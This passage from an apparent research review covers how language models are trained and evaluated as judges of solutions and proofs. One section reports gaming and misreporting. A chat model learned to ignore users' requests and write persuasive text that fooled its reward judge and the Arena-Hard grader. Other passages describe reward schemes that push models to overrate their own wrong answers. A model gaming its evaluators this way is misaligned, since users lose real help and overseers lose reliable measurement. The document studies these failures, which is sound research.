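This is higher than μ whenever TPR and TNR sum to more than 100%, or equivalently, whenever balanced accuracy exceeds 50%. For example, if the model proposes correct steps 80% of the time, accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, about 92% of the steps it accepts are correct. Its chance of getting ten steps in a row correct then rises from 11% to 45%.

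However, the two kinds of mistake have different effects. The model in this example needs about 13 attempts to complete ten steps. If it accepted only half of the right steps, it would need about 22 and might reach its limit before finishing. Accepting wrong steps lowers accuracy but doesn't use up extra attempts.

After reinforcement learning, the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more incorrect ones, so the training made them more lenient rather than better at telling the two apart. Their accuracy rose on multiplication problems like those in training but barely changed on longer ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that false rejections did more harm under a limited budget, and that a general shift towards acceptance is easy to learn.

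Yu and colleagues acknowledge that models this small may not behave like large language models, but two of their results match findings from larger ones. The small models were too lenient when checking, as weak judges of mathematics usually are. Learning to check also helped some of them solve problems even with checking switched off, much as judging practice helped the Qwen2.5 models.

### Training both skills together

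If rewards for answers don't teach reliable checking, developers can also reward the model's verdicts on those answers. RISE, a method from 2025, does this during reinforcement learning by having the model judge its own solutions as a separate task, which takes extra computation. In FABSVer, the model writes its reasoning, answer and verdict in a single output, which cut training time to 51–71% of RISE's.

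FABSVer gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer and its verdict on that answer are both right, 0.5 if only the answer is right, 0.25 if only the verdict is right, and 0 if both are wrong. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is *q* for a verdict of "correct" and 0.5*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) for a verdict of "incorrect". The reward therefore favours approving any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right, even if it is probably wrong.

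Pan and colleagues compared FABSVer with RISE and with training on solving alone, taking figures for the last two from the RISE paper. The models were trained from Qwen2.5 base models, which had no chat training. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Each model judges its own answers, so if it approved every answer, its score would equal the share of problems it solved. The last column shows the score it would get by rejecting every answer.

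| Model size | Training | Problems solved (%) | Right verdicts (%) | If it rejected everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solving only | 24.0 | 26.8 | 76.0 |
| 1.5 billion | RISE | 24.4 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 1.5 billion | FABSVer | 26.6 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 3 billion | Solving only | 32.5 | 35.8 | 67.5 |
| 3 billion | RISE | 33.5 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 3 billion | FABSVer | 33.9 | 77.0 | 66.1 |
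| 7 billion | Solving only | 41.7 | 46.6 | 58.3 |
| 7 billion | RISE | 42.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 |
| 7 billion | FABSVer | 44.1 | 73.7 | 55.9 |

The models trained only to solve problems scored only 3 to 5 points higher at checking answers than they would have by approving every answer. This fits the claim in several earlier papers, cited by Pan and colleagues, that RLVR leaves models overconfident in their own answers. At 7 billion parameters, training to solve problems raised the share of problems solved from 17.5% to 41.7% but lowered the share of correct verdicts from 50.5% to 46.6%.

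Joint training produced far better verdicts, but the raw scores exaggerate the improvement because most of the answers were wrong. The smallest RISE model would have done slightly better by rejecting everything. FABSVer's lead over that strategy is about 6 points for the smallest model, 11 for the middle one and 18 for the largest. Larger models therefore seem to have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even though their raw scores were lower. (Pan and colleagues write that larger models consistently had higher self-verification scores, which their own table contradicts for FABSVer.)

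Early in training, the FABSVer models approved almost all of their own answers. Their reward for verdicts still rose because more of those answers were right. The models started to identify their own errors only when their progress in solving problems slowed, and the reward for verdicts then rose above the reward for answers.

Joint training can also improve solving a little. Chen and colleagues alternated between phases of training on solving and on judging. This raised the average share of problems solved by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points over training on solving alone. Mixing both tasks into every training step was less reliable and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 38.9% to 37.2%.

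### Why many reasoning models still judge well

These results seem to conflict with the benchmarks, where many reasoning models with no known training in judging still do it far better than chat models. For example, the distilled Qwen2.5-32B model scores 30 points higher than its chat counterpart at finding first errors.

Part of the explanation may be whether the model is judging its own work or another model's. A model that checks its own wrong answer by solving the problem again is likely to repeat the mistake and approve the answer. Its attempt is more likely to expose an error in another model's solution. Better solving could therefore improve a model's judgment of other models' work while leaving it overconfident about its own. The results at 7 billion parameters fit this explanation. In one study, training a model to solve problems raised its accuracy in judging another model's solutions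 by 4.4 points. In the other, such training lowered accuracy in judging the model's own answers by 3.9 points. But the two studies also used different starting models and training methods.

A judge can also solve the problem itself and compare answers, which takes no new skill at checking, but this helps little with written proofs.

Scale probably matters too. The controlled experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000 steps, compared with 10,400 for the much larger R1-Zero. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between verdict and answer rewards narrowed as models got bigger, and they suggest that pretraining already gives larger models some ability to verify their work. That would make these models better judges for a reason unrelated to being rewarded for solving problems.

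The released models were also trained on more than solving problems. The distilled Qwen model learned to imitate R1's reasoning traces, which are full of checks, and OpenAI has not published how it trained o1-mini or o3, so their training could have included practice at judging. The strong results of these models show that a model trained by these methods can judge well, but they don't show that it learned to do so from rewards for correct answers.

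## What happens when judges are themselves trained to reason?

Even if rewards for correct answers don't teach a model to judge well, developers can reward judging directly. The recipe closely follows the one for solving:

1. Researchers collect items with a known correct verdict, such as a solution with a wrong final answer, or two responses of which one is clearly better.
2. The model reads an item, reasons in writing and gives a verdict.
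3. A program compares this verdict with the known one, and a match earns the reward.

RefCritic, DeepCritic and the self-verification methods all used versions of this recipe, and Kong and colleagues trained their own judge to grade university-level proofs. The first step, getting correct verdicts, is the difficult one because most tasks don't come with them. Researchers have obtained them from distorted prompts, human labels, stronger models and even majority votes.

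### Judging open-ended answers

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama chat models to pick the better of two responses, using 22,000 pairs created without human labels. For 17,000 of the pairs, they had a model distort an ordinary chatbot request and used its answer to the distorted request as the worse response. The other 5,000 pairs came from competition mathematics, where the worse response had a wrong final answer. The smaller judge's reasoning settled at about 500 tokens per verdict, which is short for a reasoning model.

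The table compares these judges with the Llama models they started from and with DeepSeek's distilled R1 models of the same sizes, which also started from Llama but were trained to imitate R1's reasoning rather than to judge. PPE has one part on human preferences and another on answers that are right or wrong. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and ignores style. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of GPT-4o responses, and a judge gets credit for a pair only if it is right with the responses in both orders.

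| Judge | PPE, human preference (%) | PPE, correctness (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench, both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 56.4 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| Distilled R1, 8B | 59.4 | 58.4 | 69.3 | 30.5 |
| J1, 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.9 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| Distilled R1, 70B | 66.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| J1, 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
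| o1-mini | 65.7 | 71.3 | 80.8 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 88.6 | 68.9 |

Imitating R1 produced most of the improvement that J1's training did on PPE correctness and RM-Bench, but none on JudgeBench, where J1 gained 10 to 11 points. Practice at judging therefore seems to have taught these models something that imitating a good solver did not. However, o1-mini and the full R1 scored higher than J1 on JudgeBench without J1's training.

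The larger J1 judge gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on agreement with human preferences. Whitehouse and colleagues claim that J1 beats R1 on tasks without a checkable answer. It does in two RewardBench categories, Chat Hard and Safety, but R1 agreed with people's preferences more often.

### The order of the answers

On JudgeBench, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model was right 67% of the time with the responses in one order and 42% in the other. Whitehouse and colleagues tried several remedies for this. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, and in one version they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders. They also trained a judge that reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. This training required no known scores, because they rewarded the judge whenever it gave the better response of a pair the higher score.

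The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models on PPE correctness. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the order of the two responses was swapped or, for judges that score responses separately, the two scores tied.

| Judge | Right in one order (%) | Right in both orders (%) | Flips or ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing, untrained | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
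| Trained on one random order | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Trained on both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Trained on both, reward only if both are right | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Scoring separately, untrained | – | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| Scoring separately, trained | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent when the order of responses changed, but no more accurate in a single order. (The J1 scores in the earlier table come from the version without this reward.) Scoring responses separately brought a much larger apparent improvement, but counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders exaggerates it. A judge that guessed would be right in both orders only 25% of the time when comparing responses, but close to 50% of the time when scoring them separately. If half of the ties count as right, the trained scoring judge is right on 58.5% of pairs, about the same as the comparing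 judges in one order. Separate scoring therefore avoids the problem of order, but doesn't make the judge better at telling good responses from bad ones.

### Principles and repeated judgments

A judge of open-ended answers must also decide what makes an answer good. DeepSeek's judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles for each request, such as which qualities matter most and by how much, before it criticises the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether principles help. On Chat Hard, Gemma-2-27B without further training scored 59.1% with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. The last figure may be too high, because the filter kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts.

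They then trained the Gemma model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate judgments that matched the known verdict. For questions it rarely judged correctly, they gave it the correct verdict and asked for a critique, but it sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it received a reward of +1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

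Averaged over four benchmarks, the model closest to untrained scored 66.1%. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 68.7%, and both training stages together raised it to 69.9%. Removing the principles lowered it to 67.5%, so the gain depends largely on them.

DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses many times, with new principles each time, and add up the scores. Suppose two responses get 7 and 7 in one judgment, 8 and 6 in the next, and 6 and 7 in a third. The totals are 21 and 20, which breaks the tie from the first judgment. With 32 judgments, the average rose to 71.0%. It reached 72.8% when a second model, which predicts whether a judgment is correct, discarded the worse half. Using eight judgments instead of one sampled judgment improved DeepSeek-GRM by 2.7 points, but improved an ordinary judge trained from the same model by only 0.6.

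Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 300 RewardBench questions. It did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had gone through only the first stage of judge training, and they concluded that long reasoning of the kind used in mathematics does little for general judging. That conclusion now looks too strong, because R1 scored 90.6% on RewardBench in the J1 study, about level with DeepSeek-GRM's best result of 90.4%.

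### Judging steps and competition answers

ThinkPRM is a process reward model that reasons in writing about each step before giving a verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built it from existing reasoning models, which turned out to be unreliable at the task. Some tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Changing a few words of the instructions could move F1 by 3 or 4 points.

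The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview judge many solutions, kept 1,000 reasonably short judgments that matched human labels on every step, and fine-tuned four models on them without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the largest model took 4.5 hours on one GPU. F1 on the two hardest ProcessBench sets improved for all four models, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points. It must have started below 30, so much of that gain probably came from learning to finish with a usable verdict.

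A comparison with a conventional process reward model is more informative about reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues trained one from ThinkPRM's base model on 712,000 step labels, about 90 times as many as ThinkPRM used. ThinkPRM still beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. ThinkPRM also chose better answers to physics questions and better programs, although it was trained only on mathematics.

When the researchers selected judgments only by whether they were right about the final answer, instead of checking them against the human step labels, they got nearly twice as many examples but a clearly worse judge. ThinkPRM is also more likely to call a step wrong once it has called an earlier one wrong, a flaw that would affect first-error benchmarks less than others.

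Heimdall (Shi and Jin, 2025), a ByteDance model, judges only whether the final answer to a competition problem is correct, so people don't need to label its training data by hand. Shi and Jin trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They left out problems for which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because the judge could otherwise earn rewards by recognising hard problems and rejecting every solution to them. Including these problems made the judge noticeably less accurate.

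Training raised the judge's accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5% on AIME 2024 solutions by the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, compared with 80.9% for o1-mini. The starting score was no better than accepting every solution, since that solver gets about two-thirds of these problems right. AIME 2025 is a fairer test because Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to choose the final version of the judge. On AIME 2025, a majority vote over many verdicts reached about 96%, while accepting every solution would have scored 54%. That gap is far stronger evidence of skill than most judges' raw accuracies.

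Heimdall's accuracy was about 90% on answers by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini result is less impressive because most of Gemini's answers were right. Heimdall was not trained on proof problems. In a small test, it judged nine of ten proofs correctly, but eight of the ten were flawed, so rejecting all of them would have scored eight.

To choose among solutions, Shi and Jin score each answer *a* as

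*r*(*a*) − α ln(*NM*) / (*N*ₐ*M* + 1)

where *r*(*a*) is the share of verdicts in its favour, *N* is the number of solutions, *M* is the number of verdicts on each, *N*ₐ is the number of solutions that give the answer, and α is 0.1. The second term penalises answers with little evidence. With 64 solutions and 16 verdicts on each, an answer that appears once and wins 95% of its verdicts scores about 0.91. An answer that appears 30 times and wins 92% scores about 0.92, and so beats it.

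The distilled R1 solved 54.2% of AIME 2025 problems in one attempt, and majority voting levelled off at 70%. When Heimdall chose from 256 solutions per problem, the score reached 83.3%, while a perfect judge would have reached 93.3%. Heimdall's score took 64 verdicts on each solution, or over 16,000 per problem.

### Judges as training rewards

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how well reasoning judges withstand this. (This is a different group from the one behind DeepSeek-GRM.)

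gpt-oss-120b served as the gold standard, scoring answers to general requests from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models then learned to predict these scores, some directly and some after reasoning. The reasoning judges were trained first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, then with reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the rewards for training three small chat models, and gpt-oss-120b scored those models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

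Chat models trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them. The judges' own scores climbed towards the maximum of 9, while the gold standard's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Chat models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving on both the judges' scores and the gold standard's.

Ordinary tests of the judges would not have predicted the difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the non-reasoning judge's score to 89.7, but chat models still exploited it.

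Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the apparent success was partly false. Scores from the gold standard had begun to rise quickly after 700 to 1,000 training steps. A Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to neglect the user's request and write text meant to persuade a judge to score its reply highly. All 100 outputs they inspected did this. The tactic worked on gpt-oss-120b even after they revised the judge's instructions to guard against it.

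The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, the Llama model won about 90% of comparisons with a baseline model, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. The other two chat models scored much lower on this benchmark, so not every model learns such a strategy.

The study also varied how much the judges reasoned, by having 8-billion-parameter judges imitate gpt-oss-120b at three effort settings.

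| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Chat models exploited the low-effort judge most. Those trained with the medium-effort judge were better, but on average still worse than those trained with the high-effort judge.

However, chat models also exploited reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, so reasoning alone was not enough to prevent exploitation. Liu and colleagues infer that a good judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a judge that copies this reasoning also copies gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so answers that deceive the judge tend to deceive gpt-oss-120b too and are scored as successes. Human ratings of the chat models' answers could separate the two explanations,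 but the experiment used only model judges.

### Keeping the judge ahead of the solver

The judges in that experiment stayed the same while the chat models changed. Shao and colleagues instead improved the judge and the solver in turn to build DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model released in November 2025.

The proof verifier was trained first, on competition proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts' score, so giving 0.5 to a worthless proof would earn 0.5. To discourage invented faults, this reward was multiplied by a second judge's rating of the verifier's report, based on whether the faults it listed existed and justified the score. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. These ratings may overstate the improvement because they came from the same judge used in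 training.

Next, the verifier's scores became the reward for a prover. The prover writes a proof and then assesses it in the same format as the verifier. Its reward, provided the format is right, is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

where the second part again depends on both the score and the reasons. A prover that writes a worthless proof and honestly reports its faults can earn 0.24, but earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. For proofs that are either right or worthless, claiming success pays better than admitting failure only when the proof has more than an even chance of being right. FABSVer's reward, by comparison, favours approval at anything above one chance in three. The prover also has a reason to keep looking for faults and fixing them before it finishes, since a better proof earns more than an honest report on a bad one.

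Shao and colleagues argue that this works only while the verifier can catch faults that the prover cannot find and remove itself. Once the prover can remove every fault the verifier would catch, all its proofs get full marks and training stalls. The remaining errors would be those the verifier misses, and training could make them more common.

A stronger prover therefore has to supply harder examples for the verifier, but its errors are subtle and take experts a long time to find. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

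1. The verifier reads each new proof many times independently.
2. Whenever a reading reports faults, the second judge checks that report several times, and the report stands only if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label. If no report stands, the proof is labelled correct.
4. Experts label the unclear cases, or the researchers discard them.

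The procedure relies on a reported fault being easier to confirm than to find. Like Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, it gives weight to a few critical readings even if most readings turn up no fault, but it also filters out false alarms. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labels entirely. Its weakness is that the verifier would learn to accept any fault missed in every reading.

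DeepSeekMath-V2 used a lot of computation per problem to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. A verifier trained this way can support a very strong prover, but these scores don't show how much of the prover's skill came from the verifier.

### Training a judge without labels

DeepSeekMath-V2 needed experts to get started, but *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model as both solver and judge without being given any correct answers. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer stands in for the correct one. Used alone, this method reinforces any mistake the model makes consistently, so the model also judges solutions that give the most common answer, and the problem is used in training only if most verdicts are favourable. The judge is trained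 on equal numbers of solutions with the most common answer, which it should accept, and solutions with the rarest answer, which it should reject.

Judging and solving both improved. The table shows results on MATH500, where the model judges its own answers, so if it approved every answer, its judging score would again equal the share of problems it solved.

| Model | Right verdicts, before (%) | After (%) | Problems solved, before (%) | After (%) |
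|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8 | 81.2 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 77.2 | 42.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 86.5 | 50.1 | 76.8 |

The Qwen models became better judges, but by much less than the raw scores suggest. Their lead over a judge that approves every answer grew from 2–4 points to 10–12 points. They were also weak at judging harder problems. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right verdict on 58.8% of its own AIME 2024 answers, while rejecting all of them would have been right about 85% of the time. During training, the share of wrong common answers that the smallest model's judge caught rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones.

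Balancing the examples was important. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method that did not balance them, the judge ended up rejecting nearly everything, and solving performance also collapsed.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B as a judge with its thinking mode off. Within 100 steps, its average response shrank from over 500 tokens to little more than a stock sentence saying that the answer was correct or wrong. Its verdicts were clearly less accurate than those of the version that reasoned.

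## Does a better solver make a better judge?

Training can raise judging and solving by very different amounts, but among finished models the best solvers might still be the best judges. In ADVANCEDMATHBENCH, Kong and colleagues had ten models both write and judge proofs. They ran GPT-5.5 at the two effort settings compared earlier, which makes eleven entries.

### Two tasks, eleven entries

The 245 proof problems come from university exams, textbooks and a student contest. For the judging task, experts read each of the 888 proofs as a whole instead of stopping at the first error, because an early slip is often harmless and a fatal error may come later. They recorded fatal errors separately from recoverable ones.

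One of these proofs is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves with a given area. It shows that a curve with the shortest perimeter must have constant curvature and so be a circle, but never shows that a shortest curve exists. The experts called this gap fatal. They also noted a recoverable error four steps earlier, where the proof uses the wrong sign convention.

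When a judge rejects a flawed proof, gpt-oss-120b compares the judge's reasons with the experts' notes. The judge gets full credit for finding every error that matters, 0.75 for finding the main one, and 0.5 even if its reasons are wrong. The last column of the table uses these scores, while the three before it count only the verdict.

| Model | Undergraduate proofs accepted (%) | Doctoral proofs accepted (%) | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, with reasons |
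|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 53.3 | 46.1 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
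| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

The two weakest provers are also the two weakest judges, but Claude Opus 4.8, the second-best prover, is barely better than they are at judging. A rank correlation summarises the whole table. If *d* is the difference between an entry's rank as an undergraduate prover and its rank as a judge (with reasons), and *n* is the number of entries, the correlation is

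ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here Σ*d*² is 88, so ρ is 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With only eleven entries, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. Leaving out Claude raises ρ to 0.82, while leaving out the two weakest provers lowers it to 0.28.

Kong and colleagues calculated their own correlation between proving and judging on the 31 doctoral problems that appear in both tasks, and got only 0.21. They conclude that skill at proving does not reliably predict skill at judging. But the set is very small, as in the effort comparison. Most of the published true positive rates are consistent with a set of only 23 valid proofs, so a model's verdict on one proof can change its rate by about four percentage points.

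### Too lenient or too strict

On those 31 problems, better provers rejected more of the flawed proofs (correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the sound ones (−0.49). These tendencies partly cancel out in balanced F1.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example of leniency among the strong provers. It accepted 62% of the flawed proofs in the full set of 888. But when it rejected a flawed proof, its reasons earned about 92% of the possible credit, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. It may have rejected a proof only when it had found a definite error.

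In the run that Kong and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and they attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. It often objected to conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant choices of notation.

How strict a judge should be depends partly on how a valid proof is defined. In this benchmark, a proof counts as valid only if the experts found no errors, including recoverable ones, so Claude could lose marks for passing a proof whose only fault was a small slip. Judges are also instructed to be conservative about steps that lack justification, and any substantive issue a judge lists is scored as a rejection. A judge that finds a proof sound but mentions a gap could easily be scored as rejecting it. A strict prompt made GPT-5.2 reject many correct proofs in Naik and colleagues' tests, so different instructions might well change the ranking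 here.

### Errors a model rarely makes itself

Kong and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. The table compares the errors in GPT-5.5's own failed proofs with those in the flawed proofs it accepted as a judge. Structural errors include missing cases and references to the wrong earlier step.

| Main error | GPT-5.5's own failed proofs | Flawed proofs GPT-5.5 accepted | Flawed proofs Intern-S2 accepted |
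|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aim or misread problem | 41 | 11 | 34 |
| Unsupported assumption or misused theorem | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Faulty reasoning | 26 | 74 | 152 |
| Structural error | 2 | 25 | 59 |
| Other | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 94 | 112 | 251 |

Structural errors accounted for only 2% of GPT-5.5's own failures but 22% of the flawed proofs it accepted. Kong and colleagues infer that a model can avoid a type of error in its own work without being able to detect it in another proof.

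That seems right, but the figures don't show that GPT-5.5 is especially bad at detecting these errors. It will miss more errors of a given type if the proofs contain more of them, and weaker models wrote many of the proofs. Intern-S2 accepted 59 proofs with structural errors, so there were at least that many to find, and GPT-5.5, which missed 25, must have caught more than half. Eleven of those 25 were also trivial, since the mathematics was right and the fault was an incorrect reference to a step or lemma.

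A model can also reject errors as a judge that it makes as a solver. In 27 of its own failed attempts, GPT-5.5 set out to prove the wrong thing, for instance by declaring a true statement false. As a judge, it never accepted a proof with this fault, although the set may have contained few such proofs.

### How the choice of proofs affects the scores

To find difficult cases, Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2 judge each proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied. This removes blatant errors and plainly sound arguments, so every judge probably scores lower than it would on ordinary proofs. The drop should be largest for Intern-S2 and for any model that has difficulty with the same proofs.

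The problem set also excludes problems whose proofs Intern-S2 consistently accepted, which makes proving look harder as well. It is therefore a coincidence of the test's design that GPT-5.5's scores are nearly equal, at 64.5 for proving and 64.9 for judging. The two scores also have different baselines. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy as a judge is 76%, or 52% after correcting for guessing.

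### A weak prover trained to judge

The trained grader behind the proving scores provides better evidence on whether a good judge has to be a good solver. The eleven entries each attempted 245 problems four times, producing 10,780 proofs. That was too many for experts to read, so Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2 to grade them. They tested it at each stage on 94 held-out proofs.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
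|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2, untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for right verdicts | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for right verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert labels | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if all eight readings accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

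The extra expert labels made the judge too strict, because most of the difficult proofs the experts labelled were flawed. To restore the balance, the researchers had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as examples of valid ones. Requiring unanimous acceptance, which had helped lenient judges of olympiad proofs, added three more points.

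Even without that rule, a model that had proved 27% of the undergraduate problems judged better than one that had proved 64.5%. So a judge doesn't have to be the better prover if it has suitable training. But the grader receives a reference solution when it grades the benchmark, and its training included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so it might do less well on unfamiliar problems with no known solution.

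### What makes a solution hard to judge

A judge's score also depends on the problem and on the model that wrote the solution. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by having 15 models solve problems and then having each model judge all 15 models' solutions. The study used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in verbal or scientific reasoning, all with known answers that the judges didn't see. It defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

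**Difficulty of the problem.** Judges accepted correct solutions more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but their success at catching errors showed no clear trend with difficulty. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they were more likely to reject a correct solution because their own was wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the two bags end up the same is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the colour that Alice moved. GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. On the harder problems, 39.1% of its false rejections contained a mistake of its own.

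Errors by stronger models were much harder to catch. In mathematics, the chat model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so different problems don't explain the gap. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made basic mistakes or gave no final answer, while stronger models more often built a consistent argument on an early error. In one contradiction, Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted such sums as even and concluded that an odd total was impossible.

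Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better judges. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation between solving skill and balanced accuracy in judging was above 0.9, and weaker on the hardest and easiest problems. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but were about 10 points apart as judges.

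A judge that compares answers with its own can do worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one, it rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is 0. If the incorrect answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts the half that match its own and rejects the other half, so its TNR is 50%. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is why some judges scored below 50% on hard reasoning questions.

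These results come mostly from models that weren't using long reasoning. The researchers repeated the tests with the thinking modes of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and most of the pattern held. These judges also accepted correct solutions more readily on easy problems and missed more errors when the solver was strong. Unlike the other judges, they caught more errors as problems got easier. Long reasoning therefore seems to help a judge find errors mainly when the problem is well within its ability.

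### Why judges can improve without seeming to

If stronger solvers make subtler errors, a judge can improve while its score stays the same. In this invented example, each figure is the share of errors a judge catches.

| Judge | Errors by last year's solver (%) | Errors by this year's solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 70 | 20 |
| This year's | 90 | 70 |

The new judge is better than the old one on both sets of errors, by 50 points on the harder set. But someone who tests each judge only on the work of that year's latest solver will report 70% in both years.

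The drop from 70% to 20% in the top row is no larger than the drop Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B. Hard2Verify shows a milder version of the same pattern, with judges catching errors most easily in the weakest solver's work. Researchers need to give old and new judges the same solutions to tell whether judges have improved.

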